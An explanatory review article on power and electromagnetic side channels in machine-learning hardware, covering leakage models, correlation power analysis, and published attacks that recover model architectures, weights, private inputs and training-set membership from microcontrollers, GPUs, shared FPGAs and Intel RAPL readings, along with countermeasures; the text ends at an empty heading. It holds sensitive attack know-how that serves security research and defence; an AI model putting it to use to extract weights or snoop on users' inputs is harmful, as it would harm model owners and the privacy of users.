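# Power side channels in machine-learning hardware: CPUs, GPUs, FPGAs, ASICs and trusted execution environments

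## What is a power side channel, and what can it reveal about a machine-learning model?

A power side channel is an unintended leak of information about a computation through the electrical power the hardware draws. A chip's power draw varies slightly from moment to moment, depending on the operations it performs and the numbers involved, so someone who records it can infer facts that never appear in the program's output. In the late 1990s, cryptographers showed that they could extract secret keys from smart cards this way. Since about 2018, researchers have applied the same methods to machine-learning models, whose designs and learned weights are expensive to produce and whose inputs are often private.

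Changing currents also produce electromagnetic (EM) fields, and this EM side channel carries the same kind of information. Many studies of machine-learning hardware measured these fields instead of power. A small EM probe can be placed over one part of a chip, whereas the supply current combines the activity of the whole chip.

### Why power depends on data

Nearly all digital chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) technology. Transistors act as switches, and the wires and gates they drive behave like tiny capacitors. When a bit changes, the circuit charges or discharges one of these capacitors, and current flows. When the bit stays as it was, almost none does. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, a survey of the field, give the power that goes into switching, known as dynamic power, as

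P = α × C × V² × f

Here α is the activity factor, the fraction of the time that the transistors spend switching. C is the load capacitance, the charge the switched parts hold per volt, V is the supply voltage and f is the switching frequency. The data affect power through the activity factor, which varies from one clock cycle to the next with the values the circuit handles. The chip's layout fixes the capacitance, and voltage and frequency change more slowly than the activity factor.

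A chip also draws static power, the product of supply voltage and the small current that leaks through transistors at rest. Static power used to be a minor share of the total, but Sanjaya and colleagues note that it can rival dynamic power on modern chips with very small transistors. They cite one attack that used 1,500 recordings of static power to recover a complete cipher key from an FPGA.

Analysts cannot calculate a commercial chip's activity factor exactly from outside, so they use a leakage model, a simple rule that predicts how power depends on data. The usual choices are Hamming weight, the number of bits set to 1 in a value, and Hamming distance, the number of bits that change when one value replaces another. When an 8-bit register changes from 00001111 to 11110000, its Hamming weight stays at 4, so a rule based on weight predicts no change in power. The Hamming distance is 8 because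 every bit flips, and each flip uses energy.

In 2004 Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, made the case for distance as the more general rule. They wrote the measured power as

W = a × H(D ⊕ R) + b

where D is the new value, R is the value it replaces, ⊕ marks the bits in which the two differ and H counts them. The factor a converts flipped bits into power, and b takes in noise and everything else the chip is doing. If R is zero, as on a data bus that the chip clears between transfers, distance and weight come to the same thing. The model is crude. It treats a change from 0 to 1 as costing the same as a change from 1 to 0, and it assumes that all bits weigh equally. Even so, on a range of chips its predictions often correlated with the measured power at 60% to more than 90%.

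The best possible fit depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the variation in a trace caused by the value of interest divided by all other variation. The equations of Brier and colleagues imply that the squared correlation equals SNR / (1 + SNR), so an SNR of 1 gives a correlation of about 0.7 and an SNR of 0.01 gives about 0.1. The fit also worsens when the analyst can predict only some of the bits that switch together. If the analyst can predict 4 bits out of 32, the correlation drops to roughly a third of its full value. This is one reason why traces are harder to interpret when a chip does many things at once.

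### From cipher keys to neural networks

A single reading narrows the possibilities only a little. For example, 70 of the 256 values an 8-bit register can hold have a Hamming weight of 4. Cryptographers worked out how to combine such readings to recover secrets. In *Differential Power Analysis*, a June 1998 message to a mailing list, Kocher (1998) said that the company Cryptography Research had developed three related attacks on devices such as smart cards. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun (1999) published the conference paper, also titled *Differential Power Analysis*, a year later.

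A trace is a recording of power draw or EM emission over time during one computation. Simple power analysis means reading a trace directly, which mostly reveals the sequence of operations. In a trace of a smart card running DES, formerly a standard cipher, the algorithm's 16 rounds are visible. If the program takes different paths for key bits of 0 and 1, the trace also reveals those bits.

Differential power analysis targets the data being processed. The analyst guesses a small piece of the key, calculates what one bit inside the cipher would have been on each run if the guess were right, and sorts the traces into two groups by that bit's value. If the guess is right, the groups' averages differ at the moment when the chip handles that bit, whereas a wrong guess makes the groups close to random, so their averages converge as traces accumulate. In one smart-card measurement that Kocher and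 colleagues reported, the effect of a single bit was about 40 microamperes, several times smaller than the ordinary variation at that point, but averaging over 10,000 traces made it clearly visible. By the time they reported this, they had extracted keys from almost 50 products.

Correlation power analysis (CPA), the method of Brier and colleagues, replaces the two piles with a graded prediction. For each guess about the secret, the analyst predicts the Hamming weight or distance of a whole machine word on every run, then finds the guess whose predictions best match the measured power over many traces. The older test sometimes produced a taller peak for a wrong guess than for the right one because it ignored the other bits in the same word, which CPA takes into account.

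All of this works because a cipher combines something the analyst knows, a message, with something secret, a key. Neural networks do much the same. A network consists of layers, and each unit (or neuron) in a layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products, adds a learned number called a bias, and passes the total through an activation function. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, write this as

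y = activation(Σ weight × x + bias)

where x stands for the inputs and y for the output that goes on to the next layer. The activation function is a non-linear rule. A popular one, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Training is the stage in which the network acquires its weights and biases. Running the finished network on new data is inference, and that is the stage in which an observer usually collects traces.

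Layers come in different types. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, slides a small grid of weights across a picture, while a fully connected layer links every unit to every output of the layer before. Both reduce to multiplying and adding, and Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, put matrix multiplication at the majority of a network's arithmetic and running time. The hardware builds each total step by step as a partial sum:

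z(i+1) = w(i) × x(i) + z(i), starting from zero

When a new partial sum overwrites the previous one in a register, the number of bits that flip depends on the weight w. An observer who knows the input x and wants to find w is in roughly the same position as a codebreaker who knows the message and wants the key.

Recovering a model's weights only roughly resembles recovering a cipher's key. A cipher scrambles its data thoroughly, which makes a wrong guess about the key quick to detect, but a weighted sum doesn't. When the hardware rounds its numbers, two different weights can also produce identical sums. Qaiss and colleagues argue that these differences make exact weights much harder to recover than keys, even from a noiseless simulated signal, and that nobody has yet recovered all the exact weights of a realistic model under realistic conditions.

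### The hardware

A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor of a computer or phone and runs a program's instructions in one or a few streams. Microcontrollers put a modest processor and its memory on a single chip and run compact models inside sensors, wearables and appliances.

A GPU (graphics processing unit) applies the same instruction to many pieces of data at once. This suits matrix multiplication, so GPUs are the usual hardware for large models. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and have dedicated units for matrix arithmetic, called Tensor Cores.

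An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip of general-purpose logic blocks that the customer configures into a circuit after manufacture. Engineers choose FPGAs for models that must respond quickly and use little energy, and cloud providers such as Amazon rent them out.

An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip whose circuit is fixed at the factory for one kind of job. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), for example, is an ASIC for neural networks. Some experimental designs do the arithmetic inside the memory that holds the weights.

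A trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Intel's SGX, is a hardware-isolated area within a processor. It is designed to protect code and data even from the machine's operating system or owner, but isolation alone does not smooth out variations in the power that the protected code draws.

### What can leak

*SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of physical attacks on neural networks, classifies the secrets in a deployed model as architecture, parameters and inputs. Recent work adds a fourth category, membership, which is whether a particular record was in the training data.

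Architecture means a model's layers and their sizes. It is often the easiest thing to detect, since layers of different types draw power in different patterns and for different lengths of time. Companies treat it as a trade secret, but it may be most useful to an outsider as a step towards copying or fooling the model. Many products use a standard design with publicly available weights, so identifying the design may be enough to download a working substitute. Every parameter-extraction method that Horváth and colleagues reviewed either recovered the architecture first or assumed it. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used architectural details inferred from a GPU's power and temperature to build stand-in image models, and inputs designed to mislead the stand-ins misled the originals more than 93% of the time on average. In most of the published successes, the researchers assumed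 that the target resembled common designs, which considerably shortens the list of possible answers.

The parameters are the weights and biases. Together with the architecture, they are a copy of the model, and training a large model can cost tens of millions of dollars. A thief may not need all of them. Many companies adapt an open model with LoRA, a technique that trains a comparatively small set of additional weights, and only those weights are secret. The values also don't have to be exact if the thief wants a model that performs about as well as the original, or one on which to rehearse attacks.

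The privacy of a model's inputs matters more to the user than to the model's owner. A hospital may encrypt a scan in storage and in transit, but the model ordinarily works on the decrypted image, and the chip's power draw depends on that image. An observer can do harm without reconstructing it. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, point out that merely learning whether a medical image belongs to the class "malignant" or "benign" is a serious breach. With language models, the input is a prompt, which can contain personal facts about the user and confidential instructions from the company that runs the service.

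If a model is trained on the records of patients with a particular disease, learning that someone's record is in the training set reveals their diagnosis. In *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) tested whether power traces alone could reveal this membership, using small image classifiers running on two microcontrollers. Their attack scored up to 0.907, where the score is the probability of ranking a random member above a random non-member and 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

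That figure came from a network that was right on 94% of its 2,000 training images but only 19% of new ones. It had memorised its examples, which is what membership tests detect. A better-trained network of the same design, which read handwritten digits and was right on 92% of new images, leaked much less, and the score fell to 0.62. With false alarms limited to 1% of non-members, the method caught about 20% of the members in the first case and 1.4% in the second, which is barely better than chance. Sanjaya and Mishra also gave their observer major advantages: physical access, knowledge of the architecture and of each candidate's true label, an identical device to practise on, and separate data of the same kind.

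### Where the observer stands

What an observer can learn depends heavily on how close to the computation the measurement is made. A probe near the device gives the most detailed view. It samples the supply current or the EM field millions or even billions of times a second, fast enough to follow individual steps of a calculation. Edge devices such as cameras, drones and cars are the natural setting for this kind of measurement, because they are sold with a model inside to buyers whom the model's owner has no reason to trust. In a data centre, few people besides the operator could place a probe close enough.

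In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used EM measurements from this position to extract 8-bit weights from a two-layer convolutional network on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA module for edge devices. They also detected EM leakage from a much larger GPU, running a language model, at a distance of 100 cm and through glass. They call this long-range analysis exploratory, and it is a proof of concept that falls far short of stealing a language model from across a room.

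Inspectors could also use power side channels. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) examines a current probe that an outside auditor would own and attach to a GPU's power supply to identify the class of work it is doing, such as training a language model. The chip's own meters could supply similar information, but they are read by software the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could interfere with the readings.

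A sensor on the same chip removes the need for physical access. On an FPGA shared by several customers, one customer can configure some of the logic as a circuit whose timing shifts with the supply voltage, which in turn responds to what the other customers' circuits are computing. Etim and colleagues used such a sensor to reconstruct, in colour, 224 × 224-pixel photographs that another circuit on the chip was processing. Earlier attacks using on-chip sensors had recovered only 28 × 28-pixel greyscale images. However, the observed circuit was only the first layer of a network, which the researchers had isolated to create favourable conditions, and generative models supplied some of the detail and colour in the pictures. Amazon still assigns each of its cloud FPGAs to one customer at a time, so the attack is not yet possible on that service.

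Power telemetry, the energy and power readings that a chip's built-in meters make available to software, requires no special hardware. Intel and AMD processors provide it through RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), and NVIDIA GPUs through NVML (NVIDIA Management Library). The readings have legitimate uses. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), for example, is a tool that uses them to calculate how much energy a language model takes to run. For spying, however, the readings are coarse. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) notes that NVML's power figure is averaged over one second, during which a chip with a 1 GHz clock goes through a billion cycles.

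Broad features of a model remain detectable despite that averaging. Chaudhuri and colleagues took about seven readings a second, with ordinary user privileges, and identified the family of a language model with 95% accuracy and that of a vision model with 91%, in each case from among eight public models they had profiled beforehand. Finer details leave a weaker signal. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an unprivileged account to read the power of a whole GPU while a language model, holding a user's earlier text in its internal memory, answered repeated public requests. They estimated the user's age from the readings with an average error of 9.64 years, compared with 11.33 years for guessing the median age every time. The test covered 60 synthetic authors, and the observer knew the model and could calibrate against reference sessions,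 so the result is evidence that private data affect power readings, but not yet much of a threat to privacy.

Slow readings can still leak secrets. The PLATYPUS attack recovered AES keys from Intel's processor-level readings, even though each reading covered many encryptions, because they all used the same key. Fu and colleagues recount that Linux restricted access to the interface as a result. After Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, the company said that operators should disable telemetry in more sensitive environments, such as confidential computing and GPUs partitioned among several users. Disabling telemetry only requires a configuration change, but it does not protect against a probe on the power supply.

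## Which features of hardware and model code determine the leakage?

An observer using the same equipment can learn very different things from two chips running the same model, because the SNR of the values of interest differs between them. That SNR depends on what else switches at the same instant or within the same measurement. Part of this depends on how many multipliers the chip has and how data move between them. The rest depends on the number format, the software library and the compiler.

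### The partial sum

The main link between a model's weights and a chip's power is the partial sum:

z(i+1) = w(i)·x(i) + z(i), with z(0) = 0

When one register holds the sum throughout, the energy of each step rises roughly with the Hamming distance between z(i) and z(i+1), which depends on both the weight and the input. Suppose the sum is 15, or 01111 in binary, and the next input is 1. A weight of 1 brings the sum to 16 (10000) and flips five bits. Weights of 2 and 3 bring it to 17 (10001) and 18 (10010), and each flips four bits, so this reading cannot distinguish them. Readings with other inputs can. If the sum is again 15 but the input is 3, a weight of 2 flips three bits and a weight of 3 flips four.

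Weights are easier to tell apart from the running total than from the first product alone. Doubling a binary number only moves its digits one place to the left, so before anything is added to the product, an attacker predicts the same number of bit flips for a weight and its double, whatever the input. In *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021) attacked a small FPGA design, and the true first weight ranked only about 50th among 256 candidates when they considered its product alone. The confusion largely disappeared once the sum included later products. Hamming distance also fitted this kind of hardware far better than Hamming weight. In a larger array, they recovered three of nine weights from 20,000 traces using Hamming distance, but none from 460,000 using Hamming weight.

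### Serial and parallel arithmetic

A simple processor updates one partial sum at a time, while an accelerator (hardware built for this arithmetic) updates many on every clock cycle. Measuring the accelerator chip's total power therefore shows only the combined effect of these updates.

Suppose 1,000 registers in a parallel design switch together. Assume that their values are independent, that each contributes the same variance v to the power, and that nothing else adds noise. The variances of independent quantities add, so the total is 1,000v and one register supplies 0.1% of it. That register's SNR is 1/999, and even a perfect prediction of its power would correlate with the chip's power at only about 0.03. In a serial design, the one register that switches supplies nearly all the data-dependent variance. An observer of the parallel chip can compensate by averaging traces, but the number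 needed rises roughly in proportion to the number of registers.

Real chips violate all of these assumptions. Registers with longer wires use more energy per flip, and flipping some bits at a multiplier's input takes more energy than flipping others. An EM probe picks up the registers nearest to it more strongly. Most importantly, the registers are often not independent, because accelerators save time and energy by giving the same input to several units at once.

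In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) studied units that multiply a shared input by different weights. In a simulation without noise, the correct weights no longer stood out from wrong guesses at about 15 parallel units. On a real FPGA with eight units, 100,000 traces were not enough to recover any weight. Even with a single unit on the FPGA, the correct guess correlated with the measured power at about 0.79, and the best wrong guess at 0.77. In the simulation, these correlations were 1 and roughly 0.2.

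More traces do not necessarily solve this problem. Averaging suppresses random noise, but it does not remove the pattern produced by a neighbouring unit that processes the same input, because that pattern repeats whenever the input does. Li and colleagues recovered all three weights from a single column of units with 20,000 traces. In a grid of three columns, the same method recovered only one column's weights after 460,000 traces, and it also failed on the other two columns in a noise-free simulation. Some pairs of units in the grid had correlated activity, with correlations of up to 0.29, because they depended on the same input.

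Parallelism still does not guarantee safety. Li and colleagues, who had an identical device to practise on, recovered all nine weights from 40,000 traces of the target. Brosch and colleagues suggest that designs with more than 15 units sharing an input need no extra protection against measurements of overall power, but they considered an observer who models one unit at a time and has no practice device. Both teams tested tiny arrays and slowed them to 1 or 1.5 MHz to get clear measurements, so neither result shows exactly how many parallel units would protect a commercial chip.

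### Which data stay in place

Many accelerators arrange their units in a systolic array, a grid in which each unit passes data to its neighbours on every clock cycle. Designers call the pattern of movement the dataflow and name each type after the data that stays in place. *FHECore* (2026), a GPU design for computing on encrypted data, describes the three most common types, and *SCALE-Sim* (2018), a simulator of systolic arrays, uses the same names.

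In an output-stationary array, weights and inputs stream through while each unit keeps its own partial sum, so the register goes from z(i) to z(i+1), as in the formula. In a weight-stationary array, the design that Google's TPU uses, each unit keeps a weight while inputs and partial sums move. A register that held the partial sum for one input then receives the corresponding sum for the next input. The number of bits that flip depends on both inputs and on the weights that contributed to the sums, so a leakage model written for an output-stationary array gives wrong predictions for a weight-stationary one. An input-stationary array keeps the inputs in place and streams the weights past them.

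Dataflow also determines which units interfere with one another. In the weight-stationary grid that Li and colleagues tested, the column furthest from where the inputs entered was exposed because the inputs went no further. Brosch and colleagues caution that their limit of 15 units may not apply to systolic arrays, whose units often work on different inputs at the same moment. Units working on different inputs behave more like the independent registers in the worked example, adding noise that averaging can reduce.

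### Number formats

The number of bits that flip when a value changes depends on the number format. Computers usually store signed integers in two's complement, where −1 is all ones, so changing a 32-bit integer register from 1 to −1 flips 31 bits. Standard floating-point numbers keep the sign in a separate bit, so the same change flips only one.

The format also limits how many values a weight can have. A binary weight has two possible values and an 8-bit integer has 256, while a 32-bit floating-point number has about 4.3 billion. Horváth and colleagues found that published attacks on binary networks recovered between 99.99% and 100% of the weights they targeted, and that errors were more common in formats with more bits. They expect 8-bit floating-point numbers, which chip makers now promote for both training and inference, to make the search for a weight's value easier, though they did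 not test this. A longer format leaves more candidates to tell apart, though it does not by itself weaken the signal. The rounding of floating-point sums also makes exact recovery harder.

Small processors often lack circuits for floating-point arithmetic and do it in software, using a sequence of simpler instructions. *Leaky Nets* (2021) found that the time an ARM Cortex-M0+ microcontroller took for a floating-point multiplication depended on the numbers being multiplied. A power trace shows how long an operation lasts as well as how much power it draws, so changing the number format can add timing as a second source of leakage.

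### Branches and skipped zeros

Code can also leak by doing different work for different data. An ordinary ReLU compares a number with zero and then branches to one of two paths. The paths may contain different instructions, and the processor may take longer to branch one way than the other. A trusted execution environment isolates this code but does not remove its branches.

The choice of activation function is often easier to detect than the data. In *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026) measured about 12 clock cycles for ReLU, 221 for sigmoid and 403 for tanh on an ARM Cortex-M4. Sigmoid and tanh are smooth functions that require more arithmetic than ReLU, and their times also varied with the input. Specialised accelerators mostly avoid this problem. In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, Lee,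 Ashok and colleagues (2024) explain that these chips generally have no conditional branches and can calculate ReLU with a circuit that always takes the same number of cycles. Coarser timing differences remain, such as the duration of a whole layer.

Some hardware and software skips multiplications by zero. The saving depends on how many zeros the data contain, and ReLU produces many of them. On microcontrollers, *Leaky Nets* used skipped multiplications to tell zero from non-zero pixels. This reproduced handwritten digits on a plain background reasonably well, but not general images. *FeatureBleed* (2026) found that Intel's AMX, the matrix unit in recent Xeon processors, runs faster when more of the numbers are zero, and that the number of zeros reflects private attributes in the data. It reports the same leak on an NVIDIA A100 GPU.

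A chip may run faster on zeros because it skips them or because it draws less power. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on software for training language models, timed one type of matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA B300 GPU with different weights. Compared with random weights, all-zero weights cut the time by 39%, and setting every weight to the same constant cut it by 34%. Repeated values may have flipped fewer bits and so reduced the power draw, which lets a GPU at its power limit run at a higher clock speed. The experiment was a single run that recorded neither power nor clock speed, so it can't establish the cause. *FeatureBleed* still found an effect with the clock frequency locked, which is evidence that the hardware in its tests did skip zeros. Either mechanism would let an observer learn something about the data from timing alone.

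### Why layers remain visible when single values do not

Parallelism hides changes in one value much better than changes in all of them. If each bit in 1,000 32-bit registers has an even chance of flipping, an average of 16,000 bits flip in each cycle, and the total typically varies by about 89. One register's own variation, about three flips, is hidden by that variation. But if a new layer lowers the average by just one flip per register, the total falls by 1,000, or 11 times its usual variation.

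These collective effects can be large when measured across a whole processor. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) multiplied matrices of the same size on an A100 GPU. It drew about 398 W with random entries and 239 W when every entry in a matrix was the same, a difference of 67%. On an AMD server CPU the difference was 19%. The arrangement of the values also mattered. Matrices that were half zeros drew as much power as fully random ones if the zeros were spread finely enough, because the values reaching each multiplier kept changing.

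Layers also differ in how many hardware units they use and how often they fetch data from memory, so even fairly similar layers can produce distinguishable traces. On an FPGA, Horváth and colleagues compared a 1 × 4 grid of weights with a 2 × 2 grid, each sliding over a 224 × 224-pixel picture. If the grid moves one pixel at a time, the numbers of multiplications differ by less than half a percent. The EM traces looked almost alike but differed slightly in duration. Traces for 3 × 4 and 4 × 3 grids were also distinguishable, although the two grids require the same number of multiplications on a square picture.

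Software can blur these boundaries. Developers often fuse layers, for example by applying ReLU to each result of a convolution before the chip writes it to memory, which removes the pause and memory traffic that would otherwise separate the two steps. Horváth and colleagues note that even counting the layers in a trace is often impossible on highly parallel FPGAs and GPUs. Batching runs several inputs through a layer together, which dilutes the contribution of each input. It also makes the layer last longer, so a slow meter is more likely to register it.

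Batching that avoids wasted work can make running time depend on the input. Some language models send each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, known as experts. If the software pads every expert's workload to a fixed size, the amount of arithmetic does not depend on the text. The Olmo-core software instead processes only the data that each expert receives. In a test that measured speed but not leakage, its median throughput fell by about 7% as the same total work became concentrated in fewer experts.

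Time resolution matters for much the same reason as parallelism. A slow meter averages over many clock cycles, so brief fluctuations cancel out and lasting differences remain. In *FinGraV* (2024), which studied GPU power measurement with a one-millisecond averaging window, the error was about 80% for a matrix multiplication much shorter than the window and 20% for one longer than the window. Faster sampling does not always help, because capacitors on the supply line spread each cycle's power into the following cycles. *Open DNN Box by Power Side-Channel Attack* (2019) found that individual parameter values barely affected a device's power unless they were zero, but that the overall proportion of zeros did affect it.

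### The same model in different software

A trained model specifies which products to add but usually not the order. If a register starts at zero and adds 15 and then 1, it goes from 0 to 15 to 16 and flips nine bits in total. Adding 1 first gives the same sum but flips only three bits, because the register goes from 0 to 1 to 16. A new library may change the order, divide a matrix into different blocks or spread the work over more units, and each change alters the power trace.

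In the B300 experiment, constant weights cut the running time by 34% when the software divided the multiplication into eight groups, but by less than 2% when it did a multiplication of equivalent size in one piece. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) lists compiler optimisation, scheduling and mixed precision (the use of several number formats in one model) among the reasons traces of neural networks are hard to predict. Converting a model from floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers changes the bits in every register and can also move the arithmetic from software to a dedicated circuit.

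Compilers can add or remove a leak without any change to the source code. Tyvodar and colleagues wrote ReLU as a conditional expression, and their compiler produced instructions that took the same time for every input. When they wrote parts of sigmoid and tanh in the same style, the timing depended on the data, so they had to replace the conditionals with explicit bitwise operations. They warn that whole-program optimisation can undo even that protection, so developers have to check the compiled program as well as the source.

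## How do CPUs and microcontrollers leak?

The same trained network produces very different power traces on a microcontroller and a server processor. A typical microcontroller has a single core, which fetches a weight, multiplies it by an input and adds the product to a partial sum before it starts on the next weight. Little else on the chip switches at the same time, so a probe can pick up the effect of individual multiplications. A server processor has many cores, each with vector units that multiply 8 or 16 numbers with one instruction. Data also move through its caches, the small memories that keep recently used values close to the cores, and other programs may share the chip. With all this activity drawing power at once, one multiplication contributes almost nothing to the chip's total power draw.

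Researchers have mostly used probes to recover weights from microcontrollers, while on server processors they have mostly used the built-in energy meter to recover architectures. The difference in results therefore comes partly from the instruments and partly from the chips.

### Weights from microcontrollers

In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) used EM measurements to reverse-engineer networks on two microcontrollers, an 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3, a type common in wearables and surveillance cameras. They recovered the number of layers, the number of units in each, the activation functions and the weights. Their observer had physical access and could feed the network known random inputs, but had no access to its training data. They removed the chips' packaging first, but said the leak would remain without this step.

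The copies worked almost as well as the originals. For a network that read handwritten digits, the recovered weights were off by 0.0025 on average and the accuracy differed by 0.01%. For an 8-bit convolutional network that classified small photographs, the accuracy differed by 0.36%. *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) cites these figures but notes that the study looked for weights only to the nearest 0.01, demonstrated the method mainly on the 8-bit chip, did not mention biases and gave few details of how to get from one weight to a whole network.

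An earlier version of the work, *CSI Neural Network* (2018), instead recovered secret inputs to a network the observer already knew. A single measurement was enough for each input tested, because a fully connected layer multiplies every input value by many weights, so one inference provides many readings that depend on the same unknown value.

An observer can extract information from some microcontrollers using timing and simple power analysis, without correlation methods. *Leaky Nets* used these techniques to recover parameters and inputs from networks with floating-point, fixed-point or binary numbers. The three microcontrollers it tested all lacked floating-point circuits. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes two remedies from *Leaky Nets*, a ReLU that always takes the same time and a special floating-point format.

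Joud and colleagues tested what leakage remains without such timing differences. They wrote a constant-time ReLU for an ARM Cortex-M7, a more powerful microcontroller whose floating-point unit finishes a calculation in one clock cycle. The EM emissions still depended on the data. In a single layer with 20 weights, they recovered every sign correctly and every value to within about 0.000003. In their largest test, a five-layer network with 64 weights, the worst error was 0.0000067. They recovered weights far more precisely than the earlier work did, without removing the chip's packaging.

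However, the 64-weight network was untrained, with only positive weights and no biases. The observer knew the architecture and the order of the calculations, could choose any inputs, and could use an identical device to find the relevant parts of each trace. Joud and colleagues also wrote the inference program and turned off compiler optimisation, so that the chip stored the result of each multiplication in memory. An optimised program might keep many of those results in registers.

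Biases were much harder to recover than weights. In a simulation of 5,000 neurons, the method found 97% of weights to within 0.001 but only 36% of biases, counting just those whose sign it had got right. A likely reason is that floating-point sums are rounded. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so adding a bias of 0.01 to a partial sum of 1,000,000 leaves the sum unchanged, and the power draw then carries no information about the bias. The observer also needs the first layer's parameters to calculate the second layer's inputs, so an early mistake spoils the estimates for every later layer. Joud and colleagues therefore questioned whether side channels alone could extract a complete modern model from a real product.

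Later work moved closer to real products. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also used a Cortex-M7, but deployed its networks with X-Cube-AI, an existing software package for microcontrollers. Its targets included a shortened MobileNetv1, a compact image-recognition design. It combined leakage from ReLU with a mathematical method that works from the network's answers, so the observer did not have to read every weight from the traces. It too turned off compiler optimisation.

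### Membership from microcontrollers

Many embedded devices never show their model's output. A sensor may only open a valve or do nothing. The usual tests for whether a record was in the training data examine the model's predictions, so they can't be used on these devices. Sanjaya and Mishra designed their membership attack for this situation and showed that power traces can partly replace the missing output.

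The experiments used an STM32F3, with a 32-bit Cortex-M4 core running at 72 MHz, and an XMEGA, an 8-bit chip with only 8 KB of working memory. Each ran small networks that sorted 16 × 16-pixel greyscale pictures into ten classes. Across four datasets and two network designs, the power-trace attack scored between 0.578 and 0.907. On the most exposed network, it scored nearly as high as a conventional attack that used all the model's output probabilities (0.945) and slightly higher than one that used only the model's chosen label (0.896).

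Most of the signal came from the end of the inference, where the program compares the ten final scores and picks the largest. The part of the trace covering this comparison was enough for a score of 0.873. Sanjaya and Mishra could also use the traces to correctly predict the model's chosen class 62% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common class, so the traces leaked information about the input as well as about membership.

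Much of the method's success came from detecting the model's mistakes. The most exposed network had memorised its training pictures, so any sign of a wrong answer suggested that the picture had not been in the training set. When Sanjaya and Mishra considered only pictures the model had classified correctly, the score fell from 0.907 to 0.685, still well above chance. More training data also lowered the score. For a network that read handwritten digits on the STM32F3, it was 0.79 after training on 200 pictures and 0.57 after 5,000.

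### What RAPL measures

Intel built RAPL to keep its processors within their power and temperature limits. The processor adjusts its clock speed and voltage to keep its average power below a set limit, so it needs a running measure of its own energy use. It keeps this measure in counters that software can also read. The counters cover several domains: the whole processor package, its cores taken together, its other components such as built-in graphics, and the main memory. Each counter gives the energy used so far, so dividing the difference between two readings by the time between them gives the average power.

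*PLATYPUS* (Lipp, Kogler and colleagues) found that the package and memory counters changed every millisecond, as Intel documents, but the counter for the cores changed every 50 microseconds. At 3 GHz, a core goes through 150,000 clock cycles in 50 microseconds and 3 million in a millisecond. A reading also includes the energy used by the other cores, because Intel does not report each core separately.

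Even so, Lipp and colleagues found that the readings depended on which instructions the processor ran. They repeated each instruction thousands of times so that the counter could register the total energy used. On one desktop chip, loading a value from memory used about 0.125 nanojoules and clearing a cache entry about 0.113. They could not tell some instructions apart. On a Xeon server chip, for example, adding one to a number used the same 0.1795 nanojoules as an instruction that does nothing. They could also tell from the memory counter whether the data a program needed were already in the cache, because fetching them from main memory takes more energy.

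Energy differences between data values were smaller. The energy used to multiply a number or load a byte rose with its Hamming weight. Lipp and colleagues measured for 627 hours to show this for all 256 possible bytes. They could not see the effect of data on an older Ivy Bridge processor, which estimates its energy use from its activity instead of measuring it. The estimate depended on the kind of work but not on the numbers involved.

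### PLATYPUS and the response

Lipp and colleagues reported the problem to Intel in November 2019 and made it public a year later. At the time, any program on a Linux machine with an Intel processor could read the counters without special permission. PLATYPUS showed how much repetition can make up for slow readings, though it did not target neural networks.

The clearest example is the recovery of AES keys by Lipp and colleagues, including one inside an SGX enclave. Each data point gave the total energy of about 16 million encryptions with the same key, and in favourable conditions they collected 2 million data points in 26 hours, covering about 34 trillion encryptions. The correlation between predicted and measured energy was only 0.018, which corresponds to an SNR of about 0.0003. But with so many data points, chance would rarely produce a correlation above 0.003, so the effect was clear.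 Under more realistic conditions, they recovered 12 of the key's 16 bytes after 277 hours of measurement, leaving few enough for a computer to find by trial and error. An earlier attack on the same type of encryption instruction, using an EM probe next to the chip, had needed 17 days of recording.

A neural network offers less repetition. An inference takes far longer than an encryption and uses up to billions of different weights, whose effects all mix in one reading. The AES result therefore does not imply that RAPL can reveal a model's weights. Background activity can also make an attack less reliable. Within 20 seconds, PLATYPUS could find where the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was in memory, although Linux places it at random to hinder attackers. On one desktop chip, a background load below 10% did not affect the success rate, but a 50% load reduced it to 22%.

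In response, Linux stopped ordinary users from reading the counters, and Intel released new microcode, the built-in instructions that control how a processor works. On machines with SGX enabled, the new microcode makes it harder to tell from the reported energy when the same instruction handles different data. It was not meant to hide differences between kinds of work, and the search for the kernel succeeded just as often on a desktop processor with the new microcode. The layers of a neural network also do different kinds of work, so the microcode may not hide the differences between them either.

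### Architectures from RAPL

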